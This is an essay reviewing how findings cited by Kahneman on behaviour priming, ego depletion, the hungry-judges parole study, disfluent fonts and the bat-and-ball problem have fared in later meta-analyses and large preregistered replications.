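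Replicability-Index pools 15 tests of the effect from eight articles published up to 2012. After a correction for publication bias, the average effect is 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true effect, an experiment with 30 students would have about a 20% chance of reaching significance, and the chance of both of Bargh's experiments succeeding would have been 4%. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals* records a later failure by Harold Pashler and colleagues with 66 people, and one of the Brussels researchers told a journalist that his team had run another study to address Bargh's criticisms and had failed again. Old-age words may slow people under some conditions, but nobody has been able to identify them.

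### Reminders of money

In 2006 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported nine experiments on reminders of money, such as a phrase about a salary or a screen saver of floating dollar bills. Students given these reminders worked almost twice as long on a hard problem before asking for help as other students did. They also picked up fewer pencils when an experimenter dropped some. When setting out chairs for a conversation, they placed them 118 centimetres apart, compared with 80 for other students. Most of the experiments had between 35 and 61 participants.

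The best-known failed replications concern a later claim that isn't in the book. In 2013 Eugene Caruso, Vohs and colleagues reported that glimpses of money made people more supportive of free markets and inequality. In *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?*, Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015) repeated four of those experiments with high statistical power and found an average effect of 0.03. They later learned that Caruso's team had left several null results out of its article. The Many Labs project repeated one of the four experiments and found the effect in only one of 36 samples. These results undermine the claim about politics, but they are only indirect evidence about the pencil and chair experiments.

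*Show Me the Money*, a 2017 article whose lead author was Caruso himself, comes closer to testing the book's claims. It reports three preregistered experiments, for which the researchers filed their plans before collecting data. The experiments tested five kinds of money reminder on 4,649 people, and one measured persistence. Four of the reminders brought money to mind, but none consistently changed anything else the team measured.

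In *Money Priming Can Change People's Thoughts, Feelings, Motivations, and Behaviors*, Vohs replied to Rohrer's team that differences between the original studies and the repeats could explain the failures. The pooled evidence leaves that possible. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) combined 246 experiments and found an average effect of 0.31, although the preregistered ones averaged about zero. The effects were largest in laboratory studies that measured behaviour after people had handled money. Counting a stack of banknotes is a much stronger cue than a screen saver, so it might change behaviour even if subtler reminders don't. Testing this would require a large preregistered study, as Lodder and colleagues recommend.

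### Smiles, soap and the other cues

Kahneman also describes a 1988 study in which Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students to hold a pen in their mouths while rating cartoons. Some held it between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, and others held it between their lips, which prevents one. The "smiling" students found the cartoons funnier, but the results were significant only by a one-tailed test, an easier standard that counts only effects in the predicted direction. Seventeen laboratories repeated the study in 2016. According to Replicability-Index, none of them found a significant effect, and neither did the combined analysis.

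The broader idea that facial expressions influence feelings has held up better. In 2022 the Many Smiles Collaboration, which included both supporters and doubters, published a test with nearly 4,000 people in 19 countries. People felt somewhat happier when they copied a smile from a photograph or deliberately moved their faces into one. The evidence that holding a pen in the mouth has the same effect was inconclusive. People who pose a smile know that they are smiling, so these results only weakly support the claim that a hidden cue can change how a person feels.

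The "Lady Macbeth effect" is the idea that guilt makes people want to wash. In one experiment, about 60 people recalled either a good deed or a shameful one, then completed word fragments. Those who recalled a shameful deed were more likely to complete S_ _P as SOAP rather than SOUP. In another experiment, with 27 people, copying out a story about harming a coworker made cleaning products more appealing. In 2014, Brian Earp and colleagues reported that they had repeated the second experiment three times with larger samples and found no effect.

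Kahneman writes that reminders of death make authoritarian ideas more appealing, but the article he cites didn't test that directly. Its participants thought about their own death and then judged people who shared or threatened their beliefs. In one of its three experiments, reminders of death led to harsher judgements of people with different attitudes, but only among participants who were already authoritarian. Many Labs 4 repeated a related experiment by the same research group, in which Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an essay praising the United States over one criticising it. The project found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Supporters of the theory disputed which laboratories the analysis should have included.

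In one study the chapter describes, people in a British university kitchen paid for tea and coffee through an honesty box, beneath a poster that showed watching eyes in some weeks and flowers in others. They paid almost three times as much in the weeks with eyes. But the analysis compared only ten weeks in one kitchen, so a few unusually generous or forgetful colleagues could have affected the result. In 2017, Stephanie Northover and colleagues combined later experiments and found no reliable effect of pictured eyes on generosity, though that isn't quite the same as honesty.

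The other finding comes from Arizona's 2000 election, in which support for a school-funding measure was higher in precincts where people voted in a school. Polling places were not assigned at random, so neighbourhoods that vote in schools may differ from those that don't. The researchers added an experiment in which pictures of classrooms and lockers increased support for school funding, but the p-values were 0.05 for the experiment and 0.036 for the election result. Researchers could test the election result with little effort using voting records from other elections.

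The table includes the chapter's remaining cues. "None well known" means that the claim still depends on the original study.

| Claim in the book | Original evidence | Best replication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age words slow walking | Two experiments, 30 students each | Doyen and colleagues: 120 students, no effect | Failed at the published size |
| Walking slowly makes old-age words easier to recognise | Three experiments, about 20 to 37 people each | None well known | Unconfirmed |
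| Money makes people persistent, selfish and solitary | Nine experiments, mostly 35 to 61 people | *Show Me the Money*: 4,649 people, no consistent effect | Doubtful |
| A forced smile makes cartoons funnier | Two experiments, about 80 to 90 students each | 17 laboratories, no effect | Failed for the pen |
| Nodding makes a message more convincing | One experiment, about 70 people, very strong result | None well known | Promising but unconfirmed |
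| Guilt makes people want to wash | Experiments with about 60 and 27 people | Earp and colleagues: no effect in three samples | Failed for cleaning products |
| Lying by phone makes mouthwash appealing, lying by email soap | About 85 people, one-tailed tests | None well known | Unconfirmed |
| Watching eyes make people honest | One kitchen, ten weeks | None well known for the kitchen | Unconfirmed |
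| Reminders of death favour authoritarian ideas | Three experiments on a related question | Many Labs 4: no effect in a related experiment | Unsupported |
| Voting in a school raises support for schools | One election and one experiment | None well known | Unconfirmed |

### Kahneman's open letter

Eight months after the Brussels results appeared, Kahneman (2012), in *Kahneman's Open Letter to Priming Researchers*, urged priming researchers to test their own findings. He called himself "a general believer" and shared Bargh's view that outsiders might lack the skill to produce such subtle effects. But he warned, "I see a train wreck looming", and expected young researchers looking for jobs to suffer first.

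Kahneman suggested a "daisy chain" of five respected laboratories. Each would choose a recent priming effect that it trusted, and the next laboratory would try to replicate it, with the first laboratory testing the fifth's choice. Each pair would send people to watch each other's procedures, film the details, test enough participants for high statistical power and promise in advance to publish the results. Kahneman thought that if four of the five effects replicated, the field's reputation would immediately be restored.

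The plan would have removed most of each side's excuses. The visits would have answered the complaint that replicators lack skill, and the promise to publish would have kept failures from going unreported. Successfully replicating five hand-picked effects couldn't have shown that hundreds of others were real, but five failures would have been very hard to explain away, because the researchers had chosen the effects themselves.

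The chain of replications never happened. It would not have been expensive, since Kahneman put the main cost at ten trips, and 400 participants would have given a replication about 98% power to detect an effect size of 0.40. In 2013 the journalist Tom Bartlett asked Bargh why he didn't run the walking experiment again. Bargh said he didn't want to burden graduate students with stigmatised research, and added, "I don't think anyone would believe me." Kahneman's plan had included filming and outside observers to address that worry.

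### Why two reviews disagree

Defenders of priming now rely mainly on meta-analysis. Dai and colleagues combined 862 effects from 351 studies that compared an incidental cue with a neutral one and measured what people did. They found an average effect of 0.37 and concluded that behaviour priming is real and robust. Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 published findings. In the 52 replications by independent teams, the average effect was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.03.

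One of the two reviews averages mostly original studies, while the other averages attempts to repeat them. The same contrast appears within Dai's data, where 843 effects without preregistration average 0.37 and 13 preregistered ones average 0.02. Dai and colleagues reply that 13 effects are too few to be decisive, that replicators also make choices that can hide an effect, and that journals may now prefer failed replications to successful ones. These cautions are fair, but even the upper end of the preregistered range, 0.24, is well below 0.37.

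Selective publication could produce an average like Dai's even if no cue had any effect. Suppose researchers test cues that have no effect, with 30 people in each of two groups. About one experiment in 40 will give a significant result in the predicted direction by chance, and the average effect in those experiments will be about 0.6. If these experiments made up three-fifths of the published results and the rest averaged zero, the average published effect would be about 0.36.

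Luck alone cannot plausibly explain the whole field, however. Three-fifths of 351 studies is about 210, and researchers would have had to run roughly 8,400 experiments to get that many positive results by luck. They would have needed far fewer if they had tried several outcome measures and reported the one that worked. So either this practice was common, or some of the effects are real, or both.

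Statistical corrections can't show which of these possibilities is right because their results depend on assumptions about the missing studies. Under severe selection, Dai's average falls to 0.27 if journals favour significant results in either direction, but to 0.03 if they favour only significant results in the predicted direction. Dai and colleagues prefer the first assumption because their data include negative effects. But a researcher who expected old-age words to slow people down and found the opposite would probably have had a harder time publishing. A third method left a small but significant effect even under severe one-sided selection, so the corrections don't prove that the effect is zero either.

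*On Priming Action*, an earlier meta-analysis of word priming by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, found a similar average effect of about 0.35. A later z-curve analysis of the same literature, described on Replicability-Index, estimated that only about 12% of the significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

Dai's average also covers much more than hidden influences. In 84% of the effects the cue was visible, and only 38% came from studies that carefully questioned participants about what they had noticed. The cues include a television commercial and a poster with a diet recipe. A dieter who eats less after reading the recipe may simply have remembered her diet. Replicability-Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that ordinary reminders can affect behaviour even if none of the chapter's stranger claims are true, and this seems right.

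The effects also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one cue. Given the spread that Dai and colleagues report, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 1.2.

The close replications are more consistent, except that their results differ by whether the replication team included an author of the original study. When it did, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded and the average effect was 0.40. None of the other 52 attempts succeeded. That is about what one would expect if the cues did nothing, since chance alone would produce about one success in 52 attempts.

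Supporters can explain this gap by skill, since the original researchers know how to set up a delicate experiment. Mac Giolla and colleagues find that hard to believe, because more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications. Also, if priming depended on subtle conditions, some independent teams should have met them by accident, and their results would have varied more than expected by chance, but they hardly did. The other explanation is that the original researchers had more freedom, or more reason, to find what they had found before. Only one of the 12 successful replications was preregistered, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

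A better objection to Mac Giolla's review concerns which studies were replicated. Sceptics tend to choose famous and surprising findings, and Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, argue that "cherry-picking specific studies to replicate" isn't a systematic test of the field. In a companion article, *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, they maintain that other priming effects are robust. Mac Giolla's review also left out experiments that measured the same people under different cues, a design that can detect smaller effects. Its near-zero average effect is therefore good evidence about the 49 findings, including several of the kind Kahneman cited, but it doesn't rule out that some incidental cues change behaviour.

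### What would settle the dispute

A better test would draw published priming studies at random from a list such as Dai's, so that neither side could choose the targets. For each study, the original laboratory and an independent one would follow the same preregistered plan, record their sessions on video and admit observers from the other side. If only the original laboratories succeeded, they would have a real skill that someone could try to identify and teach. If both failed, that would rule out the skill explanation for those effects. Many Labs 4 attempted part of this comparison for reminders of death, but it couldn't show whether expert advice helped, because the effect appeared neither with the advice nor without it.

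New studies would need much larger samples than priming researchers have normally used. Detecting an effect of 0.37 with 80% power takes about 230 people, and detecting one of 0.15 takes about 1,400. The original studies in Mac Giolla's review had a median of 57 participants, which gives only about 27% power even if the true effect matches Dai's average of 0.37. New studies would also have to ask participants carefully what they had noticed. They would need to report separately on cues that people could recognise as reminders, because evidence that a recipe affects dieters would be useful but wouldn't support the claim that words about Florida slow a student's walk.

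## Whether self-control runs down with use

Chapter 3 of Kahneman's book relies on research into ego depletion much as chapter 4 relies on research into priming, and in both fields most of the published experiments were small and found the predicted effect. Kahneman makes three main claims. The first is that mental effort and self-control draw on one limited pool of energy, so people who have just resisted a temptation do worse at a hard puzzle. The second is that glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain, restores this energy. The third is that tired, hungry judges refuse parole because refusing is the easier decision.

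### The two-task experiment

Researchers usually test for ego depletion by giving people two tasks in a row. Half of the participants, chosen at random, start with a task that takes self-control, while the others start with an easier version. Everyone then does the same second task, and the ego depletion effect is how much worse the first group does on it.

A common first task is the Stroop task, in which people see the names of colours and say what colour the letters are. This is harder when the word "BLUE" appears in red than when it appears in blue, because people have to stop themselves from reading the word. The second task can be different, such as persisting with a puzzle that has no solution, because Baumeister's theory holds that every act of self-control uses the same energy.

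Baumeister compares self-control to a muscle that tires. In 2012 Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed that people who have made an effort are still able to make another but become less willing to. The two accounts have since become hard to tell apart. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister says that depleted people performed well when his team offered them a good incentive. He concluded that they had been conserving energy rather than running out of it. Kahneman also describes depletion as partly a loss of motivation.

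### From 0.62 to almost zero

In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.67. With an effect of that size, the average depleted person does worse than about 73% of the people who had the easier first task.

Evan Carter and Michael McCullough then checked the same data for publication bias, which makes small studies report larger effects than big ones. One correction is to plot each study's effect against its sampling error, draw a line through the points and extend it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. This eliminated the depletion effect and even reversed it slightly, according to *Cognitive Reserve?*, a 2024 review.

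Carter and other colleagues later assembled a new set of studies, including unpublished ones. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that they found a reliable effect for only one kind of second task, standardised tests. As with priming, such corrections gave good reason to doubt the 0.62 estimate but couldn't establish the true figure.

Hagger then organised a replication with 2,141 people at 23 laboratories, following a plan approved in advance (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*). Participants looked for the letter "e" in words on a screen, and those in the depletion group had to follow rules about when to respond to it. The average effect on the second task was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), compared with 0.69 in the study the laboratories were repeating.

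The organisers were not hostile to the theory. In a later commentary, *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) point out that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect. Only three found an effect clearly different from zero, and in one of those the depleted group did better.

### Whether the tasks depleted anyone

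Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs replied that the replication had failed to deplete its participants. In the original version of the letter task, people first form a habit by crossing out every "e" on a page for several minutes, then have to override it when the rules change. The replication left out the first stage, so in their view there was "nothing to override".

Discover reported that Baumeister admitted recommending the task the organisers chose, though without enthusiasm. By his own account, they had rejected his other suggestions because they wanted something quick that would run on a computer, and he then passed along a task he knew nothing about.

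The replication data give his complaint some support. In a commentary with the same title as the replication, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) reanalysed the answers of 2,058 participants. The depletion group reported hardly more fatigue than the other group, and the difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Within the depletion group, people who reported more effort on the first task did worse on the second.

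That second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were not randomly assigned to make more effort. Someone who is bad at following fiddly rules under time pressure may find the first task a strain and also do badly on the second, even if the first task didn't cause the poor result. Dang also tested four ratings, and only the effort rating showed the pattern.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis answered that the task did require self-control, because people under time pressure had to suppress the urge to respond to every "e". They added that earlier researchers had reported depletion with letter tasks that had no habit-forming stage, and that many successful experiments had been just as short. This is a strong answer because, if such tasks are too weak to deplete anyone, the published successes with similar tasks need another explanation.

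Vohs tried to resolve the dispute by running a replication with better tasks. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego Depletion Effect*, asked experts on depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures:

- In the letter procedure, everyone crossed out every "e" for seven minutes. The depletion group then had to follow new rules for eight minutes, while the others carried on as before. Next, everyone tried to trace figures without lifting the pen, not knowing that two of the three were impossible.
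- In the writing procedure, people spent five minutes describing a recent trip, and the depletion group had to avoid any word containing A or N. Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

The average effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The team also compared two predictions it had set in advance, an effect of zero and an effect of around 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 results. The data were 4.4 times as likely if the effect was zero as if it was around 0.30.

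It is harder to argue that these tasks were too easy. People who had to avoid A and N rated their writing as more difficult and effortful than the others did by 3.09 standard deviations, compared with only 0.46 in the letter procedure. If effort uses up self-control, the writing procedure should have produced a much larger effect than the letter procedure, but its effect was close to zero and, if anything, smaller.

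The results contain some hints of depletion. In the letter procedure, depleted people gave up on the figures 27 seconds sooner, after an average of about 17 minutes, although they made about as many attempts. The effect was also larger among people who said the first task had tired them, but this comparison has the same weakness as Dang's. The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants, mostly for making too many errors on the letter task, not being native speakers or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister calls the outcome "perfectly mixed" and says the journal's editor had the successful analysis moved to a supplement. But the two estimates are almost the same, and neither is more than about an eighth of the 2010 figure.

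Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the project leaves the question open. It does leave open the possibility of a very small effect, but not of one as large as the older literature reported.

A second large test gave a slightly more favourable result. Dang, Barker and colleagues, in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, had 1,775 people in 12 laboratories do either the hard or the easy Stroop task. Everyone then did an antisaccade task, in which they had to resist looking at a sign flashed on one side of the screen in order to catch a letter that appeared briefly on the other. The effect was 0.10, just large enough to be significant, compared with 0.48 in an earlier experiment with these tasks. At 0.10, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group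 about 53 times in 100. A researcher would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

Baumeister argues that if the hundreds of published successes were due to luck, about as many studies should have found that depleted people did better, and that almost none have. That would follow only if researchers were equally likely to publish both results. Dang and colleagues published every laboratory's result, and the depleted group made slightly fewer errors in five of the 12.

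### Half an hour of hard work

The best evidence for Baumeister's side comes from *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), in which Dang, Xiao and colleagues made the first task much longer. People did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then one in which they had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied from one sample to another.

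| Test | Laboratories or samples | People | Demanding first task | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | Finding "e" under complicated rules | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | Stroop task | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | Letter task or restricted writing | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | Antisaccade task for 30–40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 |

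Baumeister thinks this result should settle the question, and says ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in social psychology. He invites readers to name a better-replicated one. The finding about death-penalty essays in Many Labs 2, which had an effect size of 1.82, is a good candidate.

In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht accepts the 2025 result as convincing but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue. Psychologists had known for about a century that long effort makes people perform worse. Baumeister's theory was new because it claimed that a few minutes of resisting a biscuit or making a choice could weaken self-control, and that this differed from tiredness. Inzlicht argues that the new result can't validate the more than 1,000 earlier studies, most of which used brief tasks, and that researchers should retest each claim those studies made. A study using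 the longer task would need about 320 people.

Inzlicht's reading fits the evidence better, since the effect is close to zero after a few minutes of effort and moderate after half an hour. The 2025 experiment doesn't show that all self-control draws on one pool, because both of its tasks require people to hold back a quick response to something on a screen, and they may just have grown tired of doing that. A stronger test of the theory would use the same long first task and then measure self-control in an unrelated one, such as how much people eat or how politely they answer an insult.

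Both men cite the same evidence from outside the laboratory. Doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day, and hospital staff wash their hands less often towards the end of a 12-hour shift. But a long shift brings boredom, hunger and a growing backlog as well as repeated self-control, so these patterns are better evidence for fatigue in general than for a special resource that self-control uses up.

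Doing two things at once, like mental arithmetic in heavy traffic, is difficult only until one of the tasks ends. This limit on how much people can do at once doesn't imply that self-control is a supply that runs down with use. Baumeister says he was partly inspired by the observation that people who try to diet and stop smoking together tend to do badly at both, but competing demands could equally explain that. Kahneman's chapter also covers people who try to resist a temptation while remembering a string of digits. The failed replications of ego depletion don't count against what it says about them, because those experiments gave people the tasks one after the other.

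Some researchers still use the original theory. *Illegitimate tasks and quiet quitting*, a workplace study from June 2026, assumes a limited supply of self-control to explain why employees who are given unreasonable tasks stop making extra effort. Resentment would explain their behavior at least as well.

### The glucose claim

Kahneman reports an experiment in which Baumeister's group gave people lemonade after a task that took self-control. Some of the lemonade contained glucose and the rest contained an artificial sweetener. Only the people who drank the sweetener showed the usual depletion. Kahneman took this as a sign that mental energy is more than a metaphor.

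*Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*, a 2025 paper, notes that meta-analyses have cast doubt on glucose as the mechanism. Other researchers reported that people recovered after only rinsing their mouths with a sugary drink and spitting it out, which would have given the brain no useful fuel. They suggested that the taste of sugar increases motivation. Those studies were small too, so the motivational explanation also needs better evidence.

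If a few minutes of self-control have almost no effect on the next task, as the large replications suggest, glucose has almost nothing to restore. The difference between the two drinks was then probably due to chance or selective reporting. Researchers could still test sugar after 40 minutes of hard work, when there is a real decline to reverse, but the lemonade experiment gives no reason to expect it to help.

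### The parole judges

The chapter's most memorable evidence comes from real decisions. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which Kahneman edited for its journal, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges chaired boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. They heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat, for a late-morning snack and for lunch.

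At the start of each session, the judges granted about 65% of requests. The proportion fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. About a fifth of the requests were for something other than parole, such as a move to another prison. Nearly half of the refusals were postponements. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, earlier prison terms, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan.

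Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions deplete judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing a request and leaving things as they are. Refusals did seem easier. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. But the researchers didn't measure hunger, tiredness or mood. Every break also combined food with a rest, usually of more than half an hour, so the data can't show which of the two mattered.

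The conclusion holds only if weak cases didn't tend to come last for some other reason. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed that assumption after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in each session. Danziger's team replied that the downward trend remained when they allowed for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) observes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether the trend became smaller.

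Glöckner also found a subtler problem by simulating a judge who is never tired or biased and who hears cases in random order. She has a rough time limit for each session and takes her break before any case that looks too long to finish. Since favourable rulings take longer, the cases she puts off are more often ones she would have granted.

Suppose 100 cases are waiting and the judge would grant 36 of them, the overall rate in the real data. In Glöckner's example, with five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit into the session, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. That leaves about four favourable cases and 29 unfavourable ones, so the chance that the next ruling is favourable drops from 36% to about 13%, although she treats every prisoner alike. The case she postpones becomes the first one after the break, which pushes the success rate at the start of the next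 session above 36%. Together, these shifts produced a curve much like the real one.

The simulation depends on the judge having some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared. Glöckner thinks that they or their staff may have had rough clues, such as the thickness of the file or the presence of a lawyer. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has overrun, and the decline disappeared. A drop of about 15% returned only when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had, and also made each ruling slightly resemble the one before it. Time planning could therefore explain most of the pattern or only a small part, depending on whether the judges had foresight, which nobody has established.

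The size of the decline is another reason to doubt that depletion caused it. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a d of 1.96. In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that psychologists should stop citing the study because no psychological mechanism could produce such a large effect. That is too broad as a general rule, since anchoring produced effects of up to 2.42 in Many Labs. But anchoring is strongest when people know little about the answer, and these judges had decades of experience and a case file in front of them. Even 40 minutes of deliberately tiring work in the laboratory produced an effect only about a sixth as large as the judges' decline.

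Fatigue may still have made some difference to the rulings, but the study can't show how much. This uncertainty matters outside psychology because people cite the hungry judges as a reason to use artificial intelligence in courts. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) warns against this argument on the ground that the effect is doubtful. A parole board could run a much better test by drawing lots for the order of cases and fixing in advance how many it will hear before each break.

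## Whether the two-system account needs the failed findings

Kahneman used behaviour priming and ego depletion to support a more general explanation of biases, which has three main parts. The first, which he calls the associative machine, is the way ideas automatically call up related ideas, so that people have an impression before they try to form one. The second, which he calls the lazy controller, is people's reluctance to put effort into checking that impression. The third is substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Priming was evidence for the associative machine and depletion for the lazy controller, so both ideas have lost some of their support.

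### What other evidence each part has

Kahneman's account of the associative machine has to drop its most dramatic claim, that a passing word can change what people do minutes later without their noticing. The much better tested claim that a word brings related ideas to mind still stands, and the explanation of biases needs only that. For people to guess that Steve is a librarian, the word "tidy" has to remind them of librarians, but it doesn't have to change how they behave.

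When Kahneman calls System 2 a lazy controller, he is claiming both that people have limited attention and that they are unwilling to use what they have. The limit is well established and doesn't depend on ego depletion, but the unwillingness is harder to demonstrate. As evidence of the limit, Kahneman cites a film by Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons in which viewers count the passes made by one basketball team. A woman in a gorilla suit crosses the court, in view for nine seconds, and about half the viewers don't notice her.

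Substitution never relied much on either failed literature, and some of the best evidence for it comes from logic puzzles. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reprints the results of three experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. One argument was that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Another was that no millionaires work hard and some rich people do, so some millionaires are not rich. Both arguments have the same invalid form, but 71% of people accepted the one about cigarettes and only 10% accepted the one about millionaires. Many people apparently judged whether the conclusion was believable, which is easier than judging whether it follows.

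Other researchers gave people such arguments under time pressure or while they were holding something in memory. Their answers then depended more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed logically. If the extra burden had only made people guess, both influences would have weakened. The result is good evidence that checking an impression takes time and mental capacity, and it does not depend on the findings about priming or depletion.

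### The hard-to-read font

In chapter 5 Kahneman describes a study that seemed to show how easily people could overcome their reluctance to think. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One is the bat-and-ball puzzle. Another asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

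Students who read the problems in a clear font solved 1.90 on average, and those who read them in a faint, awkward font solved 2.45. Kahneman wrote that the share making at least one mistake fell from 90% to 35%. Alter's team thought the students given the faint font had mistaken the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the study. Shane Frederick had devised the test. Across 7,367 people, the average score was 1.43 with the clear font and 1.42 with the awkward one, and none of the 16 repeats found a significant benefit from the awkward font. It slowed people only slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53.

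The original result came entirely from the widget problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the awkward font and 4 of 20 solved in the clear one. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, students with the awkward font did slightly worse. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if half the clear-font group had solved it too, the p-value would have been 0.36 and nobody would have tried to replicate the study.

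Alter and others suggested that a hard-to-read font helps only people who can solve the problems. Meyer and colleagues tested this with 2,145 people who solved all three problems after learning that the tempting answers were wrong. Before learning this, they averaged 2.46 with the clear font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit, whether or not people were good with numbers.

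### Telling people that 10 cents is wrong

The font study had suggested that many people who fail these problems could solve them if something made them try. Meyer and Frederick tested that idea more directly in 59 studies with more than 72,000 people, mostly using the bat-and-ball problem. Checking the tempting answer takes one subtraction. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs a dollar, the difference is 90 cents, not a dollar. The table gives some of their results, taken from *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a blog post on the research.

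| What the researchers told people | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | 23%, compared with 13% without the warning |
| The answer is not 10 cents | 17 to 23 percentage points more than without the hint |
| Consider whether the answer could be 5 cents | 31%, more than double the usual rate |
| Enter 5 cents as the answer | 77% |

Meyer and Frederick divide the people who first say 10 cents into the "careless", who correct themselves after the hint, and the "hopeless", who don't. The lazy controller describes the careless well but fits the hopeless less well, since they keep a wrong answer, or replace it with another wrong one, after being told it is wrong. Some of them may not have been reading. Nearly a quarter of people failed to enter an answer they had been given, and anyone that inattentive would have ignored a warning too. The warnings may therefore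 work somewhat better on people who are paying attention.

Meyer and Frederick's own explanation is that people do check their answers, but only roughly. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs 90 cents more, which is close enough to a dollar to seem right. If the two still cost $1.10 together but the bat costs only 10 cents more, subtracting gives a dollar for the ball and leaves 10 cents for the bat, which is clearly wrong because the bat should cost more. When they reduced the price difference, people slowed down and the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 57%. People seem to put in more effort when their first answer looks wrong to them, which a general warning doesn't achieve.

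### Answering the same problem twice

The bat-and-ball puzzle is usually read as showing that everyone thinks of 10 cents first and that those who solve it then correct themselves. To test this, researchers need to know people's first answers. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used a two-response method, in which people gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked. In the strictest of four experiments, they had to give the first answer before a tight deadline while doing a second task that took up their attention.

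In a typical problem, 995 IT technicians and five boxers attend an event, and people judge whether a strong person there is more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but even if all five boxers are strong and only one technician in ten is, about 100 technicians are strong. On the corrective account, people who end up answering "technician" should have first thought "boxer". Bago and De Neys found that these people's first answer was often already "technician", given quickly and with confidence.

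The two researchers reported the same kind of result from seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1* (2019). Many of the people who eventually answered 5 cents, the correct answer, had already given it under pressure. De Neys reviews this and later work in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023) and concludes that, among people who get such problems right, correcting a wrong first answer is the exception. These people are usually a minority, and most people are wrong at first and stay wrong.

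Researchers still dispute how often people reach correct answers by intuition alone. De Neys concedes that no deadline can rule out all deliberation, since the theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as slow. According to Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Meyer and Frederick accept that some people answer correctly without reflection but doubt that most correct answers arise that way. Byrd's team had people think aloud during reflection tests and found that the rate of correct answers without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%, with the highest rates on the bat and ball problem.

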